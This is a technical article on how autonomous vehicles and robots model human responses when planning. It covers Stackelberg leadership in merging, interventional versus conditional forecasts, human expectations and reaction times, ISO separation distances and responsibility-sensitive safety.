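A robot that leads can get through traffic that would stop a more cautious one. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this work, describes the results as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". In the invented example, leading raises the robot's score from 1.75 to 4 but lowers the human's from −0.5 to −8, so the robot gains efficiency partly by making the human worse off.

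The calculation assumes that the human knows the robot's plan. Because $u_H^*$ depends on the whole of $u_R$, the modelled driver can start braking before the robot car has visibly begun to move over. Sadigh first describes a human who guesses the rest of the plan from what the robot has done so far, and then assumes that the guess equals the true plan. She justifies this by arguing that people can extrapolate well enough over a short horizon. This is more plausible when the car is already halfway into the lane than when it has not yet turned its wheels.

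The robot's model of what the human wants must also be accurate. Suppose braking bothers the driver in the example three times as much as it does in the robot's model. The driver's best response is then $b = r/4$, and the robot that cuts in at $r = 4$ scores −1 instead of the predicted 4. *Stackelberg Meta-Learning for Strategic Guidance in Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning* (Zhao and Zhu, 2022) describes the same difficulty when a drone guides a ground vehicle. The leader can usually observe the follower's actions but not the reasons for them, and if its model of the follower is only approximate, the follower may not act as predicted.

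Finally, the human must respond in time. The model assumes a best response with no reaction delay, but a driver at 30 metres per second who brakes half a second late travels another 15 metres before slowing down. A driver who expects the autonomous car to give way may not respond at all.

### Safety as one term in a score

None of these planners comes with a proof that the two cars will stay apart. Each picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and a collision lowers that score. In the merge from the first section, merging pays the robot 3 if the human brakes and −100 if not, while waiting pays 1. If the robot thinks the human will hold speed with probability $p$, it merges whenever

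$$3(1-p) - 100p > 1,$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 1.9%. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.02%, but the robot will still accept some risk of a crash.

Sadigh's planner doesn't make this comparison. It assumes that the human always picks the best response, which makes $p$ zero, so the robot merges however large the penalty is. Sadigh accepts that this model of the human "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios", and the second half of her thesis treats provable safety as a separate problem.

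Fisac and colleagues put uncertainty about the human's choice back into the long-range game. The human in their model chooses an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_H)$, where $Q_H$ is the action's long-term value to the human and $\beta$ is the robot's confidence in its model. In the merge example, if the robot merges, the human gets 1 for braking and −100 for holding speed. With these payoffs as the values of $Q_H$, $\beta = 0.05$ gives a 0.6% chance that the human holds speed, and the robot merges. At $\beta = 0.03$ the chance is 4.6%, and the robot waits. Similarly, their simulated car overtook when $\beta$ was 1 and stayed behind when $\beta$ was below 0.3. Modeling this uncertainty makes the car more careful, but someone still has to choose $\beta$, and drivers' mistakes may not follow the formula.

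Even a penalty that grows without limit can fail to prevent a collision if the leader mispredicts the follower's position. Zhao and Zhu replace strict minimum distances from obstacles with a cost that tends to infinity as either robot nears the minimum. The leader calculates that cost from the follower's predicted position, so the cost can remain low while the real follower drives into an obstacle.

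### Forecasts that depend on the robot's own plan

Many newer planners replace the explicit human objective with a forecast learned from recorded traffic. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues trained a model to predict one road user's path given another's future path. A planner can enter its own plan into such a model to predict how others will move. *INTERACT* (2026) still describes this kind of conditioning as crucial for modelling how road users affect each other.

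Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that such forecasts make the robot too confident that people will yield. In recorded traffic, a driver who merged ahead usually did so because the other car was already leaving room. Suppose that in 100 recorded merges, 50 drivers on the main road had already decided to slow down and 50 had not. The merging car went ahead in 45 of the cases where the other driver was slowing and in only 5 of the rest, so 90% of the cars that went ahead had a driver yielding to them. A robot that always goes ahead will meet a yielding driver only half the time, unless its own movement causes some of the other drivers to slow down.

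The recorded data give the conditional probability $P(\text{yield} \mid \text{robot goes})$, but the robot needs the interventional probability $P(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{robot goes}))$, where *do* means that the robot's planner, which is outside the recorded situation, sets the action. Tang and colleagues point out that a conditional forecast in effect describes a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance. Sadigh's best-response model explicitly makes the same assumption.

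A simulation demonstrated the difference with two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths meet. The human drives at 8 metres per second and the robot starts at 5. At each step, the car that would arrive sooner has right of way. The robot accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second. If the human holds speed, the robot takes about three quarters of a second to gain right of way, and until then the human has no reason to yield.

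Tang and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations. In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan, some humans did not yield, and those who did began braking much later than forecast.

They looked for the same error in Trajectron++, a well-known forecasting model, using nuScenes, a set of recorded urban drives. They split the robot's next six seconds into three equal parts and used Shapley values, which divide credit among several inputs, to measure how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The two later parts should have contributed nothing, because the robot's later actions can't affect where a person is during the first two seconds unless the person knows about them in advance. Yet they accounted for almost 40% of the total improvement in average position error.

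The improvement was small, about 2.4 centimetres on average, because most recorded traffic involves little interaction. Tang and colleagues expect the error to matter mainly in the few situations where people are negotiating. The error is also hard to catch with ordinary accuracy tests. When the team blocked the route by which later robot movements affected earlier predictions, that effect fell to almost zero. But on one standard measure, the model's advantage over a model without the robot's plan also fell, from 13.4% to 4.8%, so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked the flawed version.

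A forecast can avoid the leak by moving everyone forward one step at a time. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a learned driving policy that controls every vehicle in a scene for ten seconds. To test how the other vehicles would react, the experimenters replaced one car's accelerations with constant braking for the first five seconds. This is close to an intervention, although the title calls it conditional prediction. The result still depends on the policy being right about manoeuvres that may be rare in the data. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate check for plans unlike any in the model's training data.

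### How far replanning helps

When there is plenty of room, a robot can recover from a wrong forecast of the human's response by replanning often. It carries out only a short step of its plan, then observes the human again and can back off if the human is not yielding. A planner that replans ten times a second can do this before the car has gone far.

The reply fails if the robot runs out of safe options before it changes its plan. In Tang and colleagues' example, the robot is 7.5 metres from the collision point after one second and travelling at 10 metres per second. Stopping in time would take a deceleration of 6.7 metres per second squared, which is emergency braking. A fifth of a second later, it would take 9.1 metres per second squared, about the limit for tyres on a dry road.

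Replanning also repeats the original mistake if the model of the human stays the same. The two-second planner that Fisac and colleagues tested kept replanning, but each new plan was based on the prediction that the human would accelerate. It avoided a collision by braking abruptly. A robot with less room to brake would need something outside the planner, such as a shield that overrides it, to stop in time.

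### When a wrong model serves the leader better

If the model is the problem, the obvious remedy is to correct it during the interaction. The result that a leader can do better by starting with a mistaken belief, mentioned in the first section, complicates this. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues study games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B^L u_t^L + B^F u_t^F,$$

where $L$ and $F$ stand for leader and follower. The leader plans with one belief about the follower's best response, then receives another belief partway through and replans. The follower always responds according to its true objective.

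In their open-loop example, the state is a single number that starts at 7.6, and both players want to bring it to zero with little effort. The leader wrongly believes that the follower's penalty on effort is less than half its true size. It replans after three of the five steps, still with the wrong belief. Its total cost is 1,390.6, which is lower than the 1,493.9 for a leader that knew the true penalty throughout and replanned at the same point.

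Judging by the printed controls, the mistaken leader seems to gain its advantage because the follower believes an announcement that the leader doesn't keep. The leader makes less effort at the start and announces that it will later push the state away from zero, so the follower works much harder early on. At the third step, the leader pushes towards zero instead. In traffic, this would resemble a car that appears determined to accelerate, but only until the other driver brakes.

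In the feedback example, the leader benefits without breaking an announcement. It overestimates how much the follower cares about the outcome and does almost nothing. The actual follower then makes up part of the difference, and the leader's cost falls from 347.2 to 299.4. A robot could similarly save effort by leaving collision avoidance to the other driver, as long as that driver acts to avoid the collision.

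Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues tested how often a false belief gives a lower cost than the true one, using sets of 1,000 simulations with random starting points and a horizon of 20 steps. The leader tries to follow a path and avoid the follower, who may be tracking the leader, ignoring it or avoiding it. The true belief always gave the lowest cost when the follower ignored the leader, but a false belief sometimes did better when the follower was tracking or avoiding the leader. In open-loop play, this happened more often with more frequent updates, while in feedback play the timing of the update made no difference.

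Across all the simulations, a leader with the true belief stayed closest to the lowest cost, while leaders with false beliefs did much worse on average. A leader that updated its belief from the follower's movements also came close to the best result. These results therefore don't favour using a wrong model on purpose.

Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues require costs that are convex in the state, so the cost cannot peak where the two players meet and fall away on either side, as a collision penalty would need to. A lower cost for the leader in their simulated games therefore does not mean that the leader kept a safer distance.

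## The robot actions that the human expects

The planners in the previous section assume that the human knows the robot's whole plan. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021), another version of the paper that defined "safe modulo fault", assumes that the human sees only the robot's current action and has to guess the rest of the plan.

A human who moves second must still forecast the robot's actions. Suppose a driver needs 2.5 seconds to cross in front of an automated car that is 30 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. If the car holds its speed, it arrives after 3 seconds, when the driver is clear. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops 5 metres short. If it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, it arrives after 2.1 seconds and hits the driver. If a time step lasts a tenth of a second, the driver decides whether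 to cross after seeing only one of the 25 robot actions that matter.

### Planning for the worst expected action

Let $\hat{U}_R$ be the set of actions that the human thinks the robot may take. Inala and colleagues assume that the human picks the sequence

$$\vec{u}_H^{\,*} \in \arg\max_{\vec{u}_H \in U_H^\infty} \; \min_{\vec{u}_R \in \hat{U}_R^\infty} \; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_H(x'_t, u_{H,t}, x_t).$$

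An arrow marks a sequence of actions, and the superscript $\infty$ means the sequence never ends. $U_H$ is the set of actions the human considers taking. $x'_t$ is the state just after the robot has moved, and the human's action $u_{H,t}$ turns it into $x_t$. $r_H$ is the human's reward for that step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For each action sequence they consider, the human finds the robot sequence, among those they expect, that would lead to the worst outcome. They then choose their own sequence whose worst outcome is best, carry out its first action and plan again.

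The reward for an unsafe state is minus infinity, and discounting doesn't change it because $\gamma^t$ times minus infinity is still minus infinity. The driver therefore crosses only if crossing is safe against every sequence of robot actions from $\hat{U}_R$. The driver waits if $\hat{U}_R$ includes accelerating, but otherwise ignores the actual chance that the car will accelerate, however large it is.

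Because the maximum is outside the minimum, the human looks for a single sequence of actions that works against every robot action they expect, without counting on adjusting it later. The human is the follower in the current step but plans the remaining steps like the cautious leader in the max-min calculation. A driver who expected that the car might do anything physically possible would freeze as easily as the robot in the corridor.

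Inala and colleagues require only that the human choose a sequence whose worst-case total, $J_H$, is greater than minus infinity, not necessarily the best one. The human could pick a sequence at random with probability proportional to $\exp(J_H)$, and any sequence that risks an expected collision would have probability zero. In Fisac and colleagues' model the collision penalty is finite, so the human would always have some chance of picking such a sequence.

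### Assuming a small set and having one

A designer is being cautious in assuming that $\hat{U}_R$ is small, because the robot can then rely on the human to have prepared for only a few actions. But a driver who really does expect so few actions is bold, because they leave room only for those. The crossing example shows both effects.

| | Driver allows for acceleration | Driver does not allow for it |
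|---|---|---|
| Designer assumes the driver allows for it | Driver waits and the car accelerates safely | Driver crosses and the car accelerates into their path |
| Designer assumes the driver does not | Driver waits and the car holds back needlessly | Driver crosses and the car holds its speed, so both are safe |

Underestimating $\hat{U}_R$ slows the robot down somewhat, while overestimating it can cause a crash. In the dangerous case, the car has about 1.3 seconds to notice the mistake. After that, it needs all the grip of a dry road to stop short of the driver. Inala and colleagues conclude that a designer can always assume a smaller $\hat{U}_R$ than the real one. In their other version, they give two examples of accidents caused by a real mismatch. In the first, a driver with an over-optimistic $\hat{U}_R$ ignores the other car's braking. In the second, the other car cuts in and the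 driver had not allowed for it.

### One action that the human must allow for

Since the designer doesn't know $\hat{U}_R$, Inala and colleagues assume only that it contains one known action, the robot backup action $u_R^0$. In their main tests, $u_R^0$ is gentle braking without steering.

One action is enough to keep a safe human plan safe. Suppose the human has a sequence that is safe against everything they expect. They take its first action, and the robot then takes $u_R^0$. Robot sequences that start with $u_R^0$ were among those the human considered, and a minimum over some of the sequences cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them:

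$$-\infty \;<\; \min_{\vec{u}_R \in \hat{U}_R^\infty} J_H \;\le\; \min_{\vec{u}_R \in \{u_R^0\} \times \hat{U}_R^\infty} J_H \;=\; r_H(x'_0, u_{H,0}, x_0) + \gamma \, J_H^{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $J_H^{\text{rest}}$ is the worst-case value of the rest of the human's sequence. It must also exceed minus infinity, so the human still has a safe way to continue. If the robot takes an action outside $\hat{U}_R$, the second step of this argument fails and the human's plan may no longer be safe. A separate assumption, the human backup set, covers what the human does when no safe plan exists.

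The assumption covers only the chosen action, $u_R^0$. A driver who allows for gentle braking may not allow for an emergency stop, so the proof no longer applies if the robot brakes harder than $u_R^0$ to be safe. The driver must also allow for $u_R^0$ at every moment, even on an open road where the robot has no visible reason to slow down. Inala and colleagues defend this by pointing out that human drivers sometimes stop in the road to let passengers in or out. They tell designers to choose the action by intuition about what drivers anticipate, for instance from traffic rules, which is a weak basis for an assumption that the whole proof depends on.

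The right backup action depends on the place. Stopping in a highway lane is dangerous, so the robot might pull over to the shoulder first. At an intersection, it might brake only after clearing the intersection. Inala and colleagues tested both actions with simulated humans. The robot that pulled over was safe in every run and reached its goal much faster than a conventional planner with a collision penalty. In the left-turn task, neither the robot that cleared the intersection before braking nor one that braked immediately had a collision. The robot that cleared the intersection first took slightly longer but never stopped in it.

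These simulated humans follow a "social force" model, in which forces push them away from the robot and towards their goal. They have no expectations about the robot, so the simulations cannot show whether real drivers expect a car to pull over. Expectations may also differ between drivers. A driver behind the robot may be ready for it to slow down, while a driver in the next lane is not ready for it to move into that lane.

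### How surprise delays a response

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about how drivers' expectations work. Its simulated driver imagines many possible paths for another car but favours those that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane or giving way. Without this preference, the driver would dodge other cars just because they could swerve. Once the other car breaks a norm, the driver begins to imagine further violations too, so in effect $\hat{U}_R$ starts small and then grows.

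At each step, the simulated driver measures how badly the current plan fits what now seems likely to happen, and adds this "surprise" to a running total. The driver keeps extending the current plan until the total reaches a threshold, and only then works out a new one.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data from three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car enters the driver's lane, and a car fails to give way at an intersection. They set the parameters by hand to fit the first two situations and used the same values for the third, for which the data came from a separate simulator study in Canada. They report that the model closely reproduced when people responded and which manoeuvre they chose. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo, which runs automated cars. The other vehicle in the model never reacts to the driver, so the results don't cover a robot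 that is itself adapting.

Traditional estimates gave drivers a fixed response time for each level of surprise. In 2000, Marc Green proposed about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one and 1.5 for a sudden intrusion. At 20 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels 16 metres farther before braking than one who takes 0.7. According to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, experts who reconstruct accidents use braking reaction times of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds, depending on the situation.

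Green's categories would predict the same response time at every gap between two cars, so they leave out how quickly the danger develops. In a meta-analysis of experiments where the car ahead braked, Engström found average response times from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The time gap between the two cars when the braking began explained 88% of the variation between studies. A driver close behind sees the car ahead grow larger quickly and responds quickly.

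Evidence accumulation models account for this pattern. In the standard version, the driver's evidence $D$ that they need to act changes by

$$dD = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $v$ is the rate at which evidence arrives and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. The driver acts when $D$ reaches a boundary $a$. With constant $v$ and no noise, starting from zero, this takes $a/v$ seconds, so evidence that arrives twice as fast halves the wait. A driver who half expects the event could start with $D$ already part of the way to $a$. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, point out that when a model has only one possible response, such as braking, the data cannot distinguish such a head start from a lower boundary.

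The review covers 28 publications from 2014 to 2026. In several comparisons, evidence-accumulation models described the timing of responses better than models with a fixed delay, but they did not consistently outperform other kinds of model. Most publications that estimated parameters pooled data across participants, and most did not test the model on new data. The review is therefore stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for any parameter value for a particular driver.

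It is also hard to say when a response time begins. In the crossing example, the driver can see the automated car all along. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022 to measure response time from the first surprising evidence. If the driver expects the car to hold its speed, that evidence appears when the car visibly accelerates. A driver who expected it to accelerate may not be surprised, in which case there is no response time to measure.

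Expectations can slow a person's response to a hazard even when they are about something else. In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025) found in a driving simulation that unmet expectations about distractors slowed drivers' braking but made their lane-keeping more precise.

The human in Inala and colleagues' model makes a new plan at every step, without any reaction delay. A real driver who meets an action outside $\hat{U}_R$, the set of robot actions they expect, has left no room for it and also responds late. If the automated car accelerates just as the driver pulls out, it arrives after 2.1 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond then has 0.6 seconds left.

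### Showing the next move

A robot can change what people expect by signalling, and brake lights are the most familiar example. *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations* reports a driving simulator experiment in which drivers followed a car that slowed down at various rates, with a gap of 13.4 or 33.4 metres. When the car slowed gently, at 1.7 metres per second squared from the shorter gap, drivers braked sooner if its brake lights worked. People find gentle deceleration hard to detect from the growing image of the car alone. If a robot's backup action is gentle braking, the driver behind may therefore need brake lights to notice it.

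The same experiment shows that a late response need not end in a crash. In some trials, the experimenters blocked the drivers' view for two seconds and asked them to brake only when they could see again. The drivers still had enough room to compensate by braking harder, so the smallest gap between the cars hardly changed.

A robot's movement can also be a signal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call motion *legible* if an observer can quickly work out the robot's goal from it, and *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. An arm reaching for one of two cups can swing wide to show early which one it will pick up. This motion is legible but less predictable, because an observer who knew the target cup would expect a straight reach. The car that backed up at the intersection in Sadigh and colleagues'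 experiment had a similar effect.

When a signal narrows $\hat{U}_R$, the robot must keep to the remaining actions to stay safe. If an automated car shows that it is stopping for a driver, the driver may no longer prepare for it to hold its speed. The car can then no longer safely hold its speed, and if the signal was wrong, the driver is worse prepared than with no signal. A signal that adds an action to $\hat{U}_R$, such as brake lights or an indicator, is safer because the driver prepares for more possible actions.

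### When the human sees the robot's move imperfectly

A leader also needs the follower to see its current action. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the first mover's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with the following payoffs, listed with the leader's first.

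| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, they copy it, so the leader plays S and gets 4.80. Suppose instead that one signal in a hundred is wrong. A follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader can switch to C and get 6.40, so the follower was wrong to be certain. The only stable pair of definite choices is C and C, which gives the leader 3.20, the same as in simultaneous play.

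Bagwell's result assumes that both players use pure strategies, which means they don't randomise, and that the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's actions. Every signal must be possible after every action, so that no signal proves what the leader did. The follower must also be certain about the leader's strategy before seeing the signal.

In the cutting-in example from the previous section, noise would reduce the leading robot's score from 4 to the Nash value of 3. In the merge table, both Nash equilibria remain equilibria despite the noise, so moving first no longer determines which one the players reach.

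Economists have challenged the result by relaxing its conditions. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium, involving some randomising, that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always plays S after seeing S, and plays it about half the time after seeing C. Because the leader occasionally plays C, the follower has a reason to pay attention to what it sees.

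Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that followers in real life are almost never completely certain, so they have reason to look and leaders can benefit from committing. In their example, the follower sees the leader's move with probability $p$ and otherwise sees nothing. The leader commits and gets 7 if $p$ is at least three quarters, but gets only the simultaneous-move payoff of 6 if $p$ is two thirds or less. On a road, $p$ would be the share of drivers who are looking, and a failed merge is far worse than losing one point.

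Observing the leader also takes effort, and *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small amount of such effort removes the leader's advantage just as noise does. The advantage returns if the players are only approximately rational, which describes drivers more plausibly.

In Huck and Müller's experiment, each version of the game had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With 1% noise, 13 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Practice restored much of the advantage that leaders lose in Bagwell's argument, though at 10% noise most leaders did not try for it at first. Drivers have had years of practice with one another, but someone meeting an automated car for the first time is more like a player in the first round.

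## Bounding what the human may do

A driver who is prepared for the robot's next action can still respond to it in many ways. The robot does not know $U_H$, the set of actions the human considers taking, so every safety guarantee relies on a substitute set. The table compares four substitutes.

| Substitute for $U_H$ | Who chooses it | What it promises | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every physically possible action | Standards bodies, through an assumed approach speed | The robot stops before a person reaches it | The robot slows or stops whenever someone is near |
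| Actions that count as reasonable under traffic rules | Regulators or developers | The car does not cause a collision | Other people can still cause one |
| Actions predicted from data | The developer, who also picks a probability | Safety with that probability | The promise lapses when people differ from the data |
| The human backup set | The robot's designer | Safety if the human takes a backup action when no safe plan is left | The designer has to guess how people behave in an emergency |

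### Every physically possible action

A robot that allows for everything a person could do must plan as if the person were hostile and stay out of the unsafe set for that case. Factories use a simpler rule called speed-and-separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance between a worker and a robot arm, and the arm slows as the worker approaches so that it can stop before they touch.

The current standard for robot cells is the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which ISO (2025) published in February of that year. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how it took over material from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. That specification's formula for the smallest permitted distance, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives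 it, is

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ is a margin for the person's reach, and the last two terms cover errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* rewrites the first three terms using speeds and times. If the robot moves towards the person at $v_r$, reacts in time $T_r$ and then brakes evenly for time $T_s$, they become

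$$(v_r + v_h)\,T_r + \left(\tfrac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right) T_s.$$

The assumption about human behaviour enters through the person's speed $v_h$. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, sets it at 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026).

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second for the worker, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared for the robot, and a margin of 0.25 metres. An arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.55 seconds to stop. In that time the worker could walk 0.88 metres, while the arm moves 0.35 metres. Adding the margin gives a separation distance of 1.48 metres, before measurement errors.

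The same calculation can run the other way, to find the highest speed allowed at a distance $d_0$:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s(d_0 - C)} \;-\; a_s T_r - v_h,$$

where $a_s$ is the arm's braking rate. At 1 metre the arm may move at about 0.57 metres per second, and at 0.49 metres it must stand still. This applies even to a worker who is not moving, because the formula still assumes an approach at 1.6 metres per second. An arm and a worker therefore cannot handle the same part at a bench under this rule.

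The assumed set still leaves out some physically possible actions. BSI's *Positioning of safeguards with respect to the approach of the human body* (2024), the British edition of ISO 13855, excludes running, jumping and falling. In the example, a worker who runs towards the arm at 4 metres per second from 1.48 metres away meets it after about 0.3 seconds, while it is still moving at 0.6 metres per second. The guarantee also doesn't rule out all contact, since a worker can walk into an arm that has stopped.

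The stopping time must be reliable too. A humanoid robot's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, and the robot may be walking towards the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore bases the distance between robot and person on the longest stopping time measured, and does not call the result certified.

Parma and colleagues measured how much the standard rule slows a robot arm. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds, an arm moving objects back and forth under the standard speed limit completed 41 laps and averaged 15% of its planned pace. An arm that used the worker's measured speed and acceleration, and could also leave its path to dodge, completed 994 laps. The comparison overstates how much the assumed walking speed slows the arm, because the first arm could not dodge. The second arm strayed far from its path, and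 Parma and colleagues prefer another version that limits such detours.

Using measured acceleration also makes the controller rely on a forecast, which assumes that the worker's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. If a worker stands still and then lunges, the forecast includes the lunge only once the sensors have detected it, and the margin $C$ has to cover the difference. The controller recalculates 500 times a second, which keeps that delay short.

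### Actions that the rules make reasonable

Planning for the worst case is even less workable on a road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car in the middle lane of a highway, surrounded by other cars. It can do nothing to ensure that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay in the parking lot. The three, who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, turn instead to the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers already rely on this duty when they make assumptions about how badly other people might reasonably drive. *Responsibility-sensitive safety*, or RSS, is an attempt to write those assumptions down as mathematics.

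The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose a rear car travels at $v_r$ behind a front car at $v_f$, and the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, the highest rate considered reasonable under the rules. The rear car has a response time $\rho$. In the worst case it accelerates at $a$ during that time, so it covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ and travels at most a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2 / 2b_{\min}$. The front car travels $v_f^2 / 2b_{\max}$ before stopping.

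Because the front car brakes harder, once the two speeds are equal it is the slower car from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and it is enough to check those two moments. The safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

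If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared, the rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres.

If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it stops 5 metres sooner. A rear car that kept exactly 40.4 metres and brakes at only 4 will hit it at about 6.3 metres per second. Assuming $b_{\max} = 10$ would have required a distance of 45.4 metres and prevented the collision. With no limit on $b_{\max}$, the front car could stop instantly, so the required distance becomes 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the choice of $b_{\max}$ trades realism against traffic flow, and argue that regulators should make it.

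The safe following distance depends just as much on the rear car's own braking rate. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes $b_{\min}$ as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. If $b_{\min}$ were raised to 8 m/s², the car could follow at 12.8 metres, but it would then rely on emergency braking whenever the car in front stopped suddenly.

RSS pairs the safe distance with a *proper response*. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the car has $\rho$ seconds to react and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The car can hit the one in front only after the gap has become unsafe, and the formula makes $d_{\min}$ long enough for a car that starts its response at that moment to stop in time. The same is true each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the car never hits the one in front, as long as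 that car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

In this rule the automated car is the follower. The human in front moves first, and the car needs only an upper limit on how hard they brake. The front car has no obligations under the rule, because a car that had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Without such obligations, an automated car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and apply the strictest one.

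Two cars heading towards each other in one lane need a different assumption, that the human will brake at some minimum rate. Both cars must brake, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. Suppose both travel at 15 metres per second and each may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for a one-second response time. If the car in its proper lane then brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 6, together they need about 104 metres to stop. If the human does not brake, the cars can collide even though the automated car has followed the rule.

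RSS permits such a collision because it guarantees only that the automated car will not cause one. If every road user followed the rules and the assumed limits held, there would be no accidents, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes related work by Althoff and colleagues, who compute everywhere other road users could go but leave out behaviour for which those road users alone would be to blame. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but avoiding blame does not make passengers safer.

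IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists what safety models like RSS must make assumptions about in common driving situations, such as how hard a car ahead may brake and how long its driver takes to respond. The assumptions must cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, but the standard doesn't set the numbers. One developer could therefore assume that the car ahead may brake at 8 metres per second squared and another 10, and their cars would follow at different distances.

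### A set predicted from data

Data can replace some of this judgement. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and its developers want a circle around the predicted point that contains the pedestrian 95% of the time. *Conformal prediction* provides such a circle without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. The developers take 99 recorded cases that they did not use to train the predictor, measure the error in each, and sort the errors. The 95th smallest error is the radius of the circle.

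This works because the new case's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the other 99, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In general, with $n$ recorded cases and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the radius is the error ranked $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999 cases.

The argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. A robot easily breaks this condition, because people may behave differently around it than they did in the recordings. The 95% is also an average over cases, so the predictor could be nearly always right about adults but often wrong about children.

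Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, apply a related method to what people want. In one task, a robot sorts objects into bins after seeing a few examples. The bins are for vegetables, children's toys and miscellaneous orange things, so a carrot could go into two of them. A prediction model gives each possible intent a score, and the robot keeps every intent that scores above a threshold $\lambda$. If the best action is the same for every intent it kept, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the human.

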